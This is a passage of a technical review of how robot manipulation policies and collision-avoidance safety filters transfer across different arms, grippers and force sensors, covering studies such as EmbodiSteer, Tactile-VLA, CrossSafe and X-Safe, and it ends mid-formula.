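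Real controllers cap the speed of each joint, so the hand falls behind, or leaves its straight path if the cap slows one joint more than another. In simulations in *UMI-on-Air* (Gupta, Guo and colleagues, 2025), a UR10e arm slowed down near the limits of its motion and sometimes failed its task. *Post-Grasp Kinematic Repair for Robotic Insertion via Object-in-Gripper Reorientation* (2026) warns that controllers that regulate contact force through the hand's position can become unreliable near a singularity. Its method rejects any posture with a joint within 3° of its limit and scores the rest by the smallest singular value of the Jacobian, which falls to zero at a singularity.

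### Motions that an arm can't copy

People using handheld grippers often make movements that a particular robot can't follow. In *FeasibleCap*, Yin, Li and colleagues (2026) recorded people moving a block into a bin and checked each frame against a model of a seven-joint arm. In 83.1% of frames on average, the hand would have been out of reach, a joint would have had to move too fast, or the arm would have collided with itself. Yet when the physical arm replayed the recordings, it completed the task 8 times out of 10.

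The replay probably worked because it started each path from the robot hand's current position and limited the hand to 0.25 m/s, instead of copying the original motion exactly. Its success was therefore weak evidence that the arm could follow the original motion. When a phone on the gripper warned people about infeasible movements as they made them, the share of infeasible frames fell to 14.1%, and all 10 replays succeeded.

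A grasp that works for a hand alone can fail when the hand is attached to an arm. *OmniDex* (2026) found that a Franka arm could reach between 84% and 88% of the grasps that had succeeded for a robot hand without an arm while staying within its joint limits. *DemoBridge* (2026) describes a case where copying a person's hand pose would have folded the robot close to its base and made it hit itself.

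One remedy is to delete unsuitable recordings. *Spatial-UMI-Dream* (2026) replays each recording on a simulated version of the target robot and discards the whole episode if it breaks the robot's kinematic limits. This could also delete some careful behavior, because a wide detour around a person is more likely to reach an arm's limits than a direct path. The paper does not test for this effect.

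### One policy on nine arms

In *EmbodiSteer*, Wang, Lv and colleagues (2026) tested how a policy that commands only the hand performs on different arms in a cluttered scene. They trained it in simulation on recordings of a floating gripper with no arm, using 200 demonstrations for each of three tasks: placing toast, turning on a faucet and making coffee. The training scenes contained no extra obstacles. They then ran the policy without fine-tuning on nine simulated arms, all with the same gripper and wrist-camera mounting.

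Success averaged 90.0% without obstacles. When the researchers added obstacles around the workspace, success fell to 35.7%, and the robot hit something in 57.6% of episodes.

EmbodiSteer corrects the policy's actions while the policy is generating them. The policy is a diffusion model, which refines random numbers into a sequence of hand movements, here in 16 steps. EmbodiSteer keeps a matching sequence of joint angles for the target arm. At each step, it calculates the hand path those angles produce and uses the unchanged policy to improve it slightly. It then converts the difference between the two paths into small changes in the joint angles, with a damping term that prevents large jumps near a singularity.

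Next it checks the clearance between the whole arm, modeled as a set of spheres, and the obstacles, modeled as boxes. If the clearance c is below the required margin d (5 to 10 cm, depending on the task), it looks for the change in joint angles Δq that solves

minimize ½·Δqᵀ·H·Δq, subject to ∇cᵀ·Δq ≥ γ·(d − c)

The condition requires the change to restore some of the missing clearance, and γ sets how much. The matrix H gives a large penalty to a change that moves the hand and a small penalty to one that moves only the rest of the arm. So when possible, the elbow moves out of the way while the hand continues its task.

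| | Success | Episodes or trials with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, no obstacles | 90.0% | Not reported |
| Simulation, obstacles, no correction | 35.7% | 57.6% |
| Simulation, obstacles, EmbodiSteer | 64.2% | 11.5% |
| Physical arms, no obstacles | 49 of 60 | Not reported |
| Physical arms, obstacles, no correction | 25 of 60 | 58 of 60 |
| Physical arms, obstacles, EmbodiSteer | 47 of 60 | 4 of 60 |

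In simulation, the correction lowered the collision rate by 46.1 percentage points and raised the success rate by 28.5. On two physical arms, a UR5 and a Franka Panda, it lowered the collision rate by 90.0 points and raised the success rate by 36.7. The policies used on the physical arms learned from UMI recordings.

The physical obstacles could tip over or slide, so a robot could hit one and still finish the task. Only two of the 60 uncorrected trials had no collisions, so at least 23 of the 25 successes included a collision.

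Much of the improvement came from giving the system a model of the arm, regardless of when the system used it. A simpler version, which corrected the joint angles once after the policy had finished its hand path, achieved most of the full method's improvement, with 57.0% success and collisions in 17.9% of episodes.

The correction requires the locations of the obstacles. On the coffee task, random errors of about 1 cm in their position and size lowered success from 57.2% to 44.6% and raised collisions from 2.8% to 6.8%. The tests involved no people, and a light touch counted the same as a hard blow.

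### Separating the arm from the obstacles

We can't conclude that the change of body caused the whole drop from 90.0% to 35.7%. The training scenes contained no obstacles, so the floating gripper might have hit many obstacles too. Wang and colleagues saw both hand and arm collisions, and their collision rate combines the two.

A robot can collide with obstacles this often even when its body hasn't changed. In Agarwal's simulated tests, π0.5 ran on the same kind of arm it had been fine-tuned for, and it disturbed an added object that it was supposed to leave alone in 65.6% of episodes. The tasks and obstacles differ from those in *EmbodiSteer*, so the two rates aren't directly comparable, but Agarwal's result makes it hard to attribute the collisions in *EmbodiSteer* to the new body alone.

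The full results for each arm are better evidence that the body matters. On the faucet task, all nine arms used the same policy, gripper and obstacle layouts, yet their collision rates ranged from 28% to 94%.

| Arm | Joints | Success without obstacles | Collisions with obstacles | Collisions after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KUKA iiwa 7 | 7 | 87% | 28% | 17% |
| Sawyer | 7 | 95% | 29% | 7% |
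| Kinova Gen3, seven-joint | 7 | 53% | 40% | 2% |
| Kinova Gen3, six-joint | 6 | 96% | 41% | 7% |
| xArm7 | 7 | 78% | 61% | 28% |
| UR5 | 6 | 90% | 86% | 23% |
| Rizon 4 | 7 | 73% | 88% | 88% |
| xArm6 | 6 | 99% | 89% | 30% |
| Franka Panda | 7 | 81% | 94% | 42% |

An arm's success rate without obstacles poorly predicted its collision rate with them. The xArm6, for example, had the highest success rate without obstacles but the second-highest collision rate with them. Collision rates on this task improved on average, but the Rizon 4's did not change.

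The effect of the arm depended on the layout. On the toast task, all nine arms had collision rates between 49% and 59%. The extra joint usually made little difference. The two Gen3 arms had collision rates within two percentage points of each other on every task. The xArm6 and xArm7 were 28 points apart on the faucet task but within four points on the other two.

The missing comparison is the floating gripper in the same scenes with the same obstacles. For each arm,

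effect of the body = collision rate with the arm − collision rate with the floating gripper

If the gripper alone collided in 25% of faucet episodes, for example, the body would account for about 3 percentage points on the iiwa 7 and 69 on the Panda. Recording which part of the robot made contact would also help, because some collisions, such as those at the elbow, can happen only on robots that have that part.

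Gupta and colleagues compared one policy's task success on a floating gripper that followed every command perfectly, a UR10e, and an arm carried by a drone. The policy did nearly as well on the UR10e as on the floating gripper, but much worse on the drone, particularly when the simulation disturbed the drone's position. They didn't report collision rates, so their results don't show how collisions differ between these bodies.

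Wang and colleagues also added obstacles to the demonstrations for the faucet task, again with a floating gripper. Success in the crowded scenes rose by only 2.4 points, leaving it 16.6 points below the full method. This fits the idea that a policy can't learn to keep an arm from hitting things if it was trained without one, although they didn't report a collision rate for this version.

None of these experiments tests whether learned caution survives a change of robot. The original demonstrations had no obstacles, so the policy never learned to avoid them.

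### Body-independent skill and body-dependent safety

Leaving the arm out of a policy lets the policy run on nine different arms, but safe motion depends on the arm's shape. One response is to describe the body to the policy. OmniAct, for instance, changed its direction of approach to suit the arm's length. *Embedding Morphology into Transformers for Cross-Robot Policy Learning* (Suzuki, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave π0.5 information about which joints are connected, how each one turns and where its limits are. Average success on three simulated Panda tasks rose from 19.7% to 47.4%, although success on one of them fell from 18.3% to 5.7%. When a single policy learned to control two different robots, the gain was much smaller, from 17.5% to 20.7%.

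These policies had only an eighth of the available Panda data. An ordinary π0.5 reached 66.3% success when Suzuki and colleagues fine-tuned the whole model on all of it. A description of the body may therefore improve success mainly by making up for a shortage of data. For safety, the description would also need different contents, because it lists joint limits and friction but not the length or thickness of the links, so it doesn't specify how far the elbow sticks out.

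The other response is to keep the policy independent of the body and add a model of the arm when the robot runs, as EmbodiSteer does. Safety filters can do this too, but some, like the policy, don't account for the whole arm. *WBAG* (Zhen, Jo and colleagues, 2026) points out that existing filters for VLAs typically protect a simplified shape around the end effector. Agarwal's filter also protects the wrist and forearm, but not the elbow and upper arm. Held objects matter too, since a long ladle can hit someone the gripper would have missed. *VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats a held object as an extension of the arm's last link.

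When a method accounts for the body this late, a strong correction can push the robot into situations that the demonstrations never covered, where the policy may fail. The correction can also make the motion less smooth. On the UR5 in the coffee task, most joint steps stayed about the same size, but the most abrupt change between steps was 4.6 times as large with the correction as without it.

The correction could also undo the hand's careful behavior. The part of the calculation that protects the hand's path penalizes moving the hand 1 cm about as much as tilting it 2°, whether the gripper holds toast or a full cup of coffee. Even if a policy had learned to keep a hot drink level, the correction could therefore tilt the cup and spill it while moving the elbow away from someone.

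## Grip force, touch and missing sensors

A gripper must squeeze an object hard enough to hold it without breaking it. On many robots the policy sets this force only indirectly, so a policy that holds a glass gently with one gripper, fingertip or sensor can break or drop it with another.

### What a gripper command controls

The simplest command is open or close. The policy chooses when to grip, and a setting in the gripper's software determines how hard.

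Other policies command a width. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ForceVLA*, for example, trained a VLA to output a target position and orientation for the hand and a target width for the gripper. If that width is smaller than the object, the fingers press on the object with a force of roughly

F = k × (d − w)

where d is the object's width, w is the commanded width, and k is the combined stiffness of the gripper and the object. Suppose a policy commands a width 2 mm smaller than a glass. The squeeze is 2 N if k is 1,000 N/m, but 20 N if k is 10,000 N/m. Some controllers also keep raising the motor's effort until the fingers reach the commanded width, so the squeeze climbs to the gripper's force limit.

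A policy can also command a force. In *Tactile-VLA*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a VLA to output a target force along with a target position. A controller compares the target force with the force, in newtons, that touch sensors measure. When the difference exceeds a threshold, the controller shifts the position command sent to the motors in proportion to the difference. It adjusts the gripper's width to control grip force and moves the whole hand to control how hard the held object pushes on its surroundings.

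Some policies get no force information at all. *FORTH* (2026) describes policies that learn their grip from a task reward, so they use whatever force was enough for the task. The paper doesn't treat that force as necessarily gentle. A reward for lifting a metal block, for example, wouldn't train a policy to hold it lightly.

Even when grippers have an explicit force setting, the same number can produce different forces on different grippers. The table uses force ranges from OnRobot's *Datasheet RG2* and Robotiq's *Specifications* (2019). Its last two columns assume that software maps a command between 0 and 1 evenly onto each gripper's range.

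| Gripper | Force range | Stated variation | Force at 0.1 | Force at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OnRobot RG2 | 3–40 N | ±25% | 6.7 N | 21.5 N |
| Robotiq 2F-140 | 10–125 N | ±10% | 21.5 N | 67.5 N |
| Robotiq 2F-85 | 20–235 N | ±10% | 41.5 N | 127.5 N |

A command of 0.1 therefore produces about six times as much force on the 2F-85 as on the RG2. As with the unnormalization of arm motions, the policy's output is the same and only the conversion differs. Commanding force directly in newtons would help, but the 2F-85 can't be set below 20 N, which is twice the force that counted as breaking the light bulb in *RUMI*.

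### How hard a gripper needs to squeeze

Suppose that two fingers hold a glass of mass m from opposite sides, and each presses with force N. Friction at each finger can support up to μN, where μ is the coefficient of friction between the finger and the glass. To lift the glass with an upward acceleration a, the two fingers together must support m(g + a), where g is the acceleration due to gravity. This gives

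2μN ≥ m(g + a), so N ≥ m(g + a)/(2μ)

For a 0.2 kg glass at rest, with a friction coefficient of 0.5, each finger must press with about 2 N. If the glass breaks at 10 N, the safe range is 2 to 10 N.

A faster arm raises the lower limit on grip force. Lifting the same glass with an acceleration of 5 m/s² takes about 3 N per finger. Slippery fingertips raise the limit further. With μ = 0.2, each finger must apply 4.9 N at rest and 7.4 N during that lift. A policy that learned to hold the glass with 4 N using rubber fingertips would drop it with slippery ones.

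Contact area affects the upper limit, because a small fingertip concentrates the force. If a hypothetical fruit bruises at 50 kilopascals, fingertips that touch it over 4 cm² can press with up to 20 N, but over 1 cm² they can press with only 5 N. Soft rubber usually extends the safe range at both ends, since it grips better and spreads the force.

Changing the fingertips can narrow the range of safe grip forces even if the gripper stays the same. Franka advertises easily swapped fingertips for its gripper, including 3D-printed ones. If a user replaces broad rubber pads with narrow, hard plastic ones, a force that was safe before could be too weak to hold one object and strong enough to damage another.

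The gripper's accuracy also matters. If the actual force can deviate from the setting by 25%, the RG2 could safely hold the 0.2 kg glass at settings from 3 N, its minimum, to 8 N. The 2F-140's lowest setting is already at the glass's breaking point. These comparisons assume that both manufacturers' figures refer to the force at each finger, which a team should check before copying a setting.

### What different sensors measure

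Fingertip sensors measure contact where it happens. A robot without them can estimate force from motor current. In *TA-VLA*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) calculate the torque at each joint as τ = kₜ × i, where i is the motor's current and kₜ is a constant for that motor. The Franka gripper also estimates force from current, according to TUM's *Fact Sheet Franka Emika*.

These sensors can't simply replace one another, because squeezing an object produces different signals from pushing or pulling it. When two fingers squeeze a glass equally, their forces cancel out at the wrist. A force sensor there would detect a person tugging at the glass but couldn't measure how hard the fingers grip it.

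A gripper motor can have the opposite limitation. Zhang and colleagues use the relation

τ_ext = Jᵀ × F_ext

where F_ext is the outside force on the tool, J is the Jacobian from the collision formula, and τ_ext is the resulting torque at each joint. Opening or closing the gripper doesn't move the tool's reference point, so the gripper's column in J is zero. In this model, a tug changes the torque in the arm's joints but not in the gripper. The gripper's motor current does reflect the effort of squeezing.

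In the invented table-clearing example, the first robot's fingertip sensors measured both its grip and a person's tug. If the new robot had only a wrist sensor, it could still detect a tug but could not measure how hard it was squeezing. If it could measure only the gripper's motor current, the policy might grip gently but never let go when someone tugged.

*ForceVLA* uses an estimate of the external force on the tool. This helps with inserting a plug or wiping a board, but it doesn't directly measure how hard the gripper squeezes a glass.

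### When a sensor changes

Suppose that a policy closes the gripper until a fingertip sensor reads 3 N, and the glass breaks at 10 N. If a new sensor reads c × F + b when the true force is F, and c is positive, the gripper stops at

F = (3 − b)/c

The table applies this rule to several changes. The delay row assumes that the fingers close at 20 mm/s, the 2F-85's slowest listed speed, and that the squeeze rises by 5 N per millimeter.

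| Change | When the gripper stops | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | At 3 N | Safe grip |
| No sensor, readings filled with 0 N | Never | Squeezes up to the gripper's limit |
| New sensor reads half the true force | Late, at 6 N | Tighter grip, but the glass survives |
| New sensor reads twice the true force | Early, at 1.5 N | A 0.2 kg glass slips if μ = 0.5 |
| New sensor reverses the sign | Never | Squeezes up to the gripper's limit |
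| Extra delay of 0.1 seconds | Late, at 13 N | The glass breaks |

A trained network may not follow such a clean rule, but the calculation shows which way each change is likely to push it.

**Missing readings.** Zeros can also make the gripper stop too early, depending on where the software inserts them. Zhang and colleagues normalize torque readings with statistics from the training data. If those statistics are the mean and standard deviation, a zero inserted after normalization represents the average reading. If that average was 4 N, the policy receives the equivalent of a constant 4 N and stops the gripper before it touches the glass. If the software inserts the zero before normalization, it represents no force, so the gripper never meets its stopping condition.

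Zeros are common in these models because robots have different numbers of joints. In *TA-VLA*, π0 receives a list of 32 numbers describing the robot's state. On the two-armed robot in the experiments, 14 were joint positions and the other 18 were zeros. In one version, torque readings replaced 14 of those zeros. Those 14 numbers would be zero again on a robot without torque readings.

Bad sensor readings can affect more than the grip. When Zhang and colleagues added random noise to π0's robot-state input, success at picking and placing a bottle fell from 14 to 8 out of 20 trials. Success at pushing a button fell from 5 to 0.

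A wrist force sensor also measures the gripper's weight unless software subtracts it. The Franka gripper weighs 730 g and the 2F-85 weighs 925 g. If a team replaces the Franka gripper with the 2F-85 without updating the correction, the sensor registers an extra downward force of 1.9 N.

The effect depends on the direction of the force that the policy responds to. If the policy learned to release a glass when someone pulls down with 3 N, the 2F-85's extra weight would make it let go early, at 1.1 N. With the 2F-140, which weighs 1,025 g, a pull of 0.1 N would be enough, so the robot might drop the glass with nobody touching it. But if the policy learned to stop lowering a cup when the table pushes up with 3 N, the 2F-85 would make it stop late, at 4.9 N.

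Zhang and colleagues recommend recalibrating the gravity correction when a robot picks up a heavy object. They also warn that heat can distort torque estimates based on motor current, so a similar error could develop during a long shift even if the hardware stays the same.

*FACTR* warns that a policy with force readings may still rely on the camera to decide when to stop closing the gripper. Moving the wrist camera can then make the gripper stop at the wrong time. It stops early if the fingers seem to touch the glass before they do, and late if a gap still seems visible after contact. If the fingertips are outside the picture, the visual cue to stop may never appear.

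Force sensing can compensate for a poor view, but only if the model uses the readings well. Yu and colleagues tested plug insertion with the plug and socket partly hidden from the cameras. Their model, ForceVLA, succeeded in 90% of trials, compared with 60% for π0 without force readings and 30% for π0 with raw force readings added. This experiment did not test gripping or a moved camera.

Added delay makes the gripper stop late, and it overshoots more at higher closing speeds. At 150 mm/s, the 2F-85's fastest listed speed, a 0.1-second delay would let the fingers travel an extra 15 mm. With the stiffness assumed in the table, that would add 75 N to the grip force.

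Large models are already slow enough for this to matter. *Learning Physical Interaction* (2026), a survey of robot learning with touch and force, identifies their size as a major obstacle to precise contact control. Zhang and colleagues measured about 94 milliseconds per prediction on a powerful graphics card, and the delay is longer if the robot carries out all 50 actions in a chunk before predicting again.

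*FAVLA* (2026) shortens this delay by feeding frequent force readings to a small network that can quickly update the robot's actions. This network runs more often when the large model predicts a change in contact force. FAVLA averaged 88.8% success on five physical tasks, 19.2 percentage points more than the best alternative, and reduced peak contact forces. The lower peaks are more relevant to safety than the success rate, but they don't show whether the policy would work with another robot's sensors.

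Adding a sensor that the old robot lacked can also make a model perform worse. When Yu and colleagues gave raw force readings to π0-FAST, a variant of π0, its average success rate fell from 31.0% to 14.2%. They suspect that the new input disrupted what the model had learned in pre-training. *TAP-VLA* (2026) avoids a separate input by drawing touch forces as arrows on the camera images. It succeeded in 78% of trials on four tasks, compared with under 50% for fine-tuning on images alone and for other ways of adding touch.

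### What force-aware VLAs have shown

Most experiments with force-aware VLAs test whether force readings help a robot finish a task. Yu and colleagues used a Flexiv arm to collect 244 demonstrations of five tasks, including inserting a plug and peeling a cucumber. Their model, ForceVLA, averaged 60.5% success. The original π0 averaged 37.3%, or 40.2% with raw force readings added.

Zhang and colleagues added a history of torque readings to π0 and trained it to predict future torques as well as actions. In 20 trials per task, successes rose from 5 to 18 for pushing a button and from 0 to 17 for plugging in a charger. The robot could detect a failed attempt and try again. *FR-VLA* (2026) trains the model to estimate when force readings are relevant. It had the highest average success rate in tests on five tasks and two kinds of robot.

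Kim and colleagues count excessive force and object damage as safety failures, which these headline results don't measure.

Huang and colleagues provide more direct evidence because they measured force. They recorded 100 demonstrations of inserting a USB plug "softly" and 100 of inserting it "hard". The charger demonstrations included no words about force.

| Task and instruction | Tactile-VLA | π0 |
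|---|---|---|
| USB, "softly" | 0.51 N | 2.41 N |
| USB, "hard" | 2.57 N | 2.68 N |
| Charger, "softly" | 4.68 N | 6.61 N |
| Charger, "hard" | 9.13 N | 5.69 N |

Tactile-VLA carried the distinction between "softly" and "hard" over to the charger, and π0 did not. But for "softly", Tactile-VLA applied about nine times as much force to the charger as to the USB plug. The model transferred the relative meaning of the word, not a fixed force, so a policy could correctly identify that an object needs gentle handling and still apply more force than it can withstand.

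In another test, Huang and colleagues counted a grasp as successful only if the robot lifted the object on the first attempt without visibly deforming it. Tactile-VLA succeeded with a blueberry in all 10 trials and with a paper box in 9, although neither was in its training data. π0 never succeeded with either. This is good evidence that a VLA can apply knowledge of fragile objects to new ones. However, the researchers didn't measure the force at which these objects break, and a grip can cause a bruise or a hairline crack without visibly deforming the object.

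A version of Tactile-VLA that reasons about failed attempts learned to press harder. When it failed to wipe chalk off a blackboard with 3.5 N, it raised the force to 6.7 N and succeeded. On a robot whose sensor underestimates force, the same strategy could keep increasing the force on an object the robot is already pressing too hard.

None of the three models (ForceVLA, Tactile-VLA and TA-VLA) was tested with a different force sensor without retraining. Zhang and colleagues tried their method on a second arm, a ROKAE SR, but first trained it with 200 demonstrations of that arm inserting a car charger. They show successful insertions but give no success rate.

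*Tactile-Force Alignment in Vision-Language-Action Models for Force-aware Manipulation* (2026) trains a network to relate a touch sensor's deformation to force, using more than 10 million touch readings, each synchronized with a measured force. If engineers did this for two different sensors, a policy might receive comparable force information from both. The main experiments compare success on contact-heavy tasks, so they don't show that a policy trained with one sensor would work with another.

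### Using the same grasp with a different gripper

Research on transfer between grippers has made more progress on where to grasp than on how hard to grip. In *GraspGen-X*, Han, Chao and colleagues (2026) use 12 numbers to describe a gripper: the size and position of the space its fingers sweep through when they close from fully open and from half open. They trained a model on 25 computer-generated grippers and tested it in simulation on 10 real designs, with objects it hadn't seen.

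The model scored 0.506 on a scale where 1 is perfect. A model trained only for the Franka gripper scored 0.126 without correction and 0.398 after a correction for the new gripper's finger length. On a physical UR10 arm with a Robotiq 2F-140 gripper, the first model grasped objects in 79.0% of attempts, compared with 65.2% for the corrected Franka model.

The description of half-open fingers helps because some grippers' fingertips, including the 2F-140's, move forward as they close. If a policy learned to stop just above a table using a gripper whose fingers close straight inward, it could press the 2F-140's fingertips into the table. But the 12 numbers don't include force limits, stiffness or friction, and Han and colleagues measured grasp success, not force.

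*DexGrasp-Zero* (Wu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) did include force in training. One policy was trained on four simulated multi-fingered robot hands. For each part of the hand, a contact force f above a threshold f₀ added a penalty proportional to (f − f₀)². The policy succeeded 85% of the time on two simulated hands it had not trained on. On three physical hands, it lifted and held unfamiliar objects in 82% of trials.

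The physical robots didn't supply the contact readings available in simulation, so Wu and colleagues trained a second network to infer contact from the last five steps of motion and camera data. On a new hand with stiffer joints, a finger might slow down because of friction, and the network could mistake that for contact.

The physical tests can't show whether the force penalty produced a gentle grip, because a trial succeeded if the robot lifted an object 30 cm and held it for five seconds, regardless of how hard it gripped. The three hands lifted a plastic wine glass in 14 of 15 trials, but it might have survived a grip that would break real glass.

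Other cross-gripper studies also focus on successful grasps. *T(R,O) Grasp* (2025) reports more than 70% success on altered versions of its training hands, as long as they stayed similar enough to the originals. *XGrasp* (2025) tested its grasp detection in 60 attempts on a physical ABB YuMi robot.

| Study | New gripper or hand without retraining? | What it measured |
|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | No | Task success |
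| Zhang and colleagues | No | Task success |
| Huang and colleagues | No | Task success, applied force and visible deformation |
| *FAVLA* | Not part of its main result | Task success and peak contact force |
| Han and colleagues | Yes | Grasp success |
| Wu and colleagues | Yes | Lifting and holding |

Some of the studies measured force or deformation and others changed the gripper, but none reported whether a new gripper squeezed too hard.

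### When a gentle grip can transfer

Soft fingers can keep a grasp gentle even when the policy commands a slightly wrong width. If the stiffness k is 500 N/m, closing 5 mm too far adds only 2.5 N, whereas at 10,000 N/m it adds 50 N. A policy could then move between two soft grippers without needing a precise width for every glass. However, soft fingers bend more under heavy loads and may let an object swing or slip.

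A hardware force limit can also protect an object from a bad command if it is below the object's breaking force. GlobalSpec's *Franka Emika GmbH Grippers Hand* lists a continuous force of 70 N for the Franka gripper, so that limit alone wouldn't protect the glass that breaks at 10 N. Capping the RG2's force at 8 N would protect the glass, even with the gripper's 25% deviation.

But one cap won't suit every task. With μ = 0.5, a true force of 8 N per finger can hold at most about 0.8 kg at rest, and a 2 kg jug needs almost 20 N per finger. The robot would need to choose a limit for each object, which again requires it to recognize what it is holding.

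Calibrated force commands are probably the best way to make gentle grasping transfer between grippers. If both grippers can apply 3 N accurately, a policy that commands 3 N can avoid crushing the same glass with either, even if their motors and stiffness differ. Evidence from Tactile-VLA also suggests that a model can recognize unfamiliar fragile objects and choose a lower force for them.

Calibration doesn't account for a change in friction, though. A commanded force of 3 N holds the 0.2 kg glass with rubber fingertips where μ = 0.5, but if new fingertips lower μ to 0.2, the glass slips even when the gripper applies exactly 3 N.

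## Safety filters shared across robots or computed for each one

A team that moves a policy to a new arm can add a safety filter rather than rely on whatever caution the policy still has. The filter is a separate component that checks each proposed action and replaces or alters those it classifies as unsafe. But it needs its own information about the arm, and researchers disagree about whether a filter can learn this once from many robots or engineers have to supply it again for each body.

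*CrossSafe* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) argues for sharing a safety filter across robots because detecting an obstacle, recognizing that the robot should avoid it and choosing a safe way around it are largely the same on any arm. Only the joint movements that carry out the choice differ.

In *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots*, Zhong, Liu and Wang (2026) share across robots what a model learns about how scenes change, but not safety limits such as stopping distance. They warn that a model trained on pooled data to predict these limits would "interpolate between platforms exactly where interpolation is dangerous". For example, a model trained on one light arm and one heavy arm might estimate a stopping distance between theirs for a new arm that needs more distance than either.

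### How a safety filter decides

A safety filter can work without information about how the controller chose a command. *A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control* (2021) places a filter between an arbitrary controller and a car. The filter either applies each command or modifies it in real time.

It isn't enough to check whether a command causes a collision right away. As *Human-AI Safety* (2024) explains, an action that breaks no constraint now can still lead to a state from which nothing can prevent a failure. Reachability analysis handles this with a value function:

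V(s) = max over π of [ min over t ≥ 0 of h(sₜ) ]

Here s is the current state, including speeds, and sₜ is the state at time t if the robot follows policy π from now on. The function h measures safety, for example as the distance to the nearest obstacle, with negative values for a collision. V is therefore the smallest clearance the robot would ever have if it followed the policy that best keeps it clear of obstacles. If V is negative, a collision is unavoidable.

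In a hypothetical example, an arm moves its hand at 0.5 m/s straight toward an obstacle 20 cm away and can brake but not swerve. If it brakes at 1 m/s², it stops after 12.5 cm, so V is 7.5 cm. An arm that brakes half as hard from the same speed and distance needs 25 cm, so V is −5 cm and it can't stop in time.

An exact value function, V, is the least conservative safety certificate available because it covers every state from which the robot can stay safe, according to *A Reachability-based Safety Certificate for Dynamical System Motion Policies* (2026). V also doesn't depend on the policy in use, because it assumes the best possible one. Fine-tuning alone therefore leaves V unchanged, while a new arm changes it. *One Filter to Deploy Them All* (Lin, Peng and Bansal, 2024) contrasts this with safety controllers built around one policy, which need retraining whenever someone fine-tunes that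 policy.

Computing V exactly is too slow for most robots with many joints, so researchers approximate it with a neural network or use a simpler rule.

### One filter trained on several robots

CrossSafe approximates V with a network that several robots share. It builds on HoloBrain-0, a pre-trained VLA whose internal features describe the scene in three dimensions and each moving link of the robot separately. Tabbara and colleagues keep that part frozen and add 16 numbers for each link, including its position, orientation, speed and turning speed.

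The network uses the speed of each link instead of each joint because the same joint speed moves a long link farther than a short one. Each link's position is divided by the arm's full reach, so similar postures on large and small arms give similar numbers. The network then weighs each part of the scene by its distance and direction from each link.

One part of the network, the critic, estimates the value of a proposed action by scoring every link, with the lowest scores counting most. If the result is negative, a second part, the actor, replaces the action with a small movement of each joint. All the robots use the same network weights, and a standard description file for each robot supplies its links, joints and speed limits.

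The added numbers don't include mass or braking ability, so in the braking example, the critic could tell the two arms apart only by their shape or appearance, which is the situation Zhong and colleagues warn about.

Tabbara and colleagues tested CrossSafe in simulation on five two-armed robots and five tasks, such as stacking bowls. They trained the filter on four robots at a time and tested it on all five, with 50 episodes for each robot and task. Every test scene had a drinks box in the robot's path.

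The experiment used the filter with a motion planner rather than a learned policy. The planner didn't account for the box, so it kept steering the robot toward it. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how the filter would work with a policy that already avoids some collisions.

| Robot | Collisions without filter | Filter trained on this robot and three others | Filter trained on the other four |
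|---|---|---|---|
| Piper | 51.6% | 29.3% | 56.0% |
| Franka Panda | 66.0% | 57.1% | 60.4% |
| ARX-X5 | 75.2% | 42.5% | 40.0% |
| UR5 | 61.2% | 56.9% | 48.4% |
| Aloha | 66.4% | 13.3% | 44.4% |
| Average | 64.1% | 39.8% | 49.8% |

The filter reduced collisions on four of the five held-out robots. The Franka is the most demanding of these because it has seven joints per arm and the other robots have six. On the Piper, the filter made collisions more common. They rose on three tasks, stayed the same on one and fell slightly on another.

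The ARX-X5 and UR5 had fewer collisions when the filter had not trained on them. Each held-out result comes from a single trained filter, so chance differences between training runs may explain some of the pattern. A team with a new robot couldn't tell in advance whether its result would resemble the ARX-X5's or the Piper's.

Tabbara and colleagues also trained filters on one robot each to see what sharing adds. On robots not used in their training, these single-robot filters had a collision rate of 54.4%, compared with 49.8% for filters trained on four robots. The variety of robots may not fully explain the difference, because the four-robot filters also started with four times as many recordings. On the robot it was trained on, a single-robot filter had a collision rate of 37.6%, about 12 percentage points lower than the rate for four-robot filters on new robots.

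The filter reduced collisions most on the Aloha, from 66.4% to 13.3% when it had trained on that robot, but average task success there fell from 24.0% to 2.2%. A robot that rarely completes its task has fewer chances to hit anything. Across all the robots, success fell from 32.2% to 23.7% on training robots and to 29.4% on held-out ones.

The average contact force on training robots also fell, from 179.6 N to 113.6 N, but this average includes collision-free episodes as zeros. Dividing by the collision rate gives about 280 N per colliding episode without the filter and 285 N with it, so the filter made collisions on those robots less frequent but did not reduce their force. The same calculation gives about 207 N on held-out robots.

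The results are less certain for a physical robot that is new to the system. HoloBrain-0 may have been trained on data from the held-out robots, so they were definitely new only to the filter. The full calculation also takes 73 milliseconds, longer than the 40 milliseconds between controller commands. Tabbara and colleagues acknowledge that the filter provides no formal guarantee and that collision rates remain relatively high.

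### Finding safe movements from the robot's own geometry

*X-Safe* (Beaudin, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026), first titled *Any-Body Guard*, avoids training a filter. Its method uses a simulator that contains the target robot's geometry and the position and size of nearby objects. To switch to another arm, the user loads a different robot description.

Before each action, X-Safe considers a small range of possible changes to every joint angle. For an arm with two joints, this range would be a square, with one joint's change along each side. X-Safe samples 1,024 points in the range and checks whether the arm would collide with an object or itself at each one. It then cuts away parts of the range with straight boundaries and samples again, up to 12 times, until few enough samples would result in a collision. The part that remains is the safe region.

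The filter then shrinks the policy's action a without changing its direction:

a_safe = a × (distance to the edge of the safe region) / (distance to the edge of the full range)

It measures both distances from the arm's current position, in the direction of the action. Suppose one joint could turn 0.9° but the safe region ends at 0.3°. It then cuts each proposed turn to a third, so 0.6° becomes 0.2°, and 0.3° becomes 0.1° even though it was already within the safe region. The arm therefore slows as it approaches an obstacle. A policy might learn a similar habit from careful operators, but here the slowing comes from the geometry of the arm in use.

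If the last round of sampling still finds too many collisions, X-Safe moves the arm toward the center of the remaining region. In simulation, it did this in about 4% of time steps. When Beaudin and colleagues made the arm stop instead, task success fell from 66% to 44%, because the arm got stuck near obstacles.

### What the guarantee covers

X-Safe's guarantee concerns the region, not the particular action. If the sampling test passes, then

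P(more than a fraction ε of the region collides) ≤ δ

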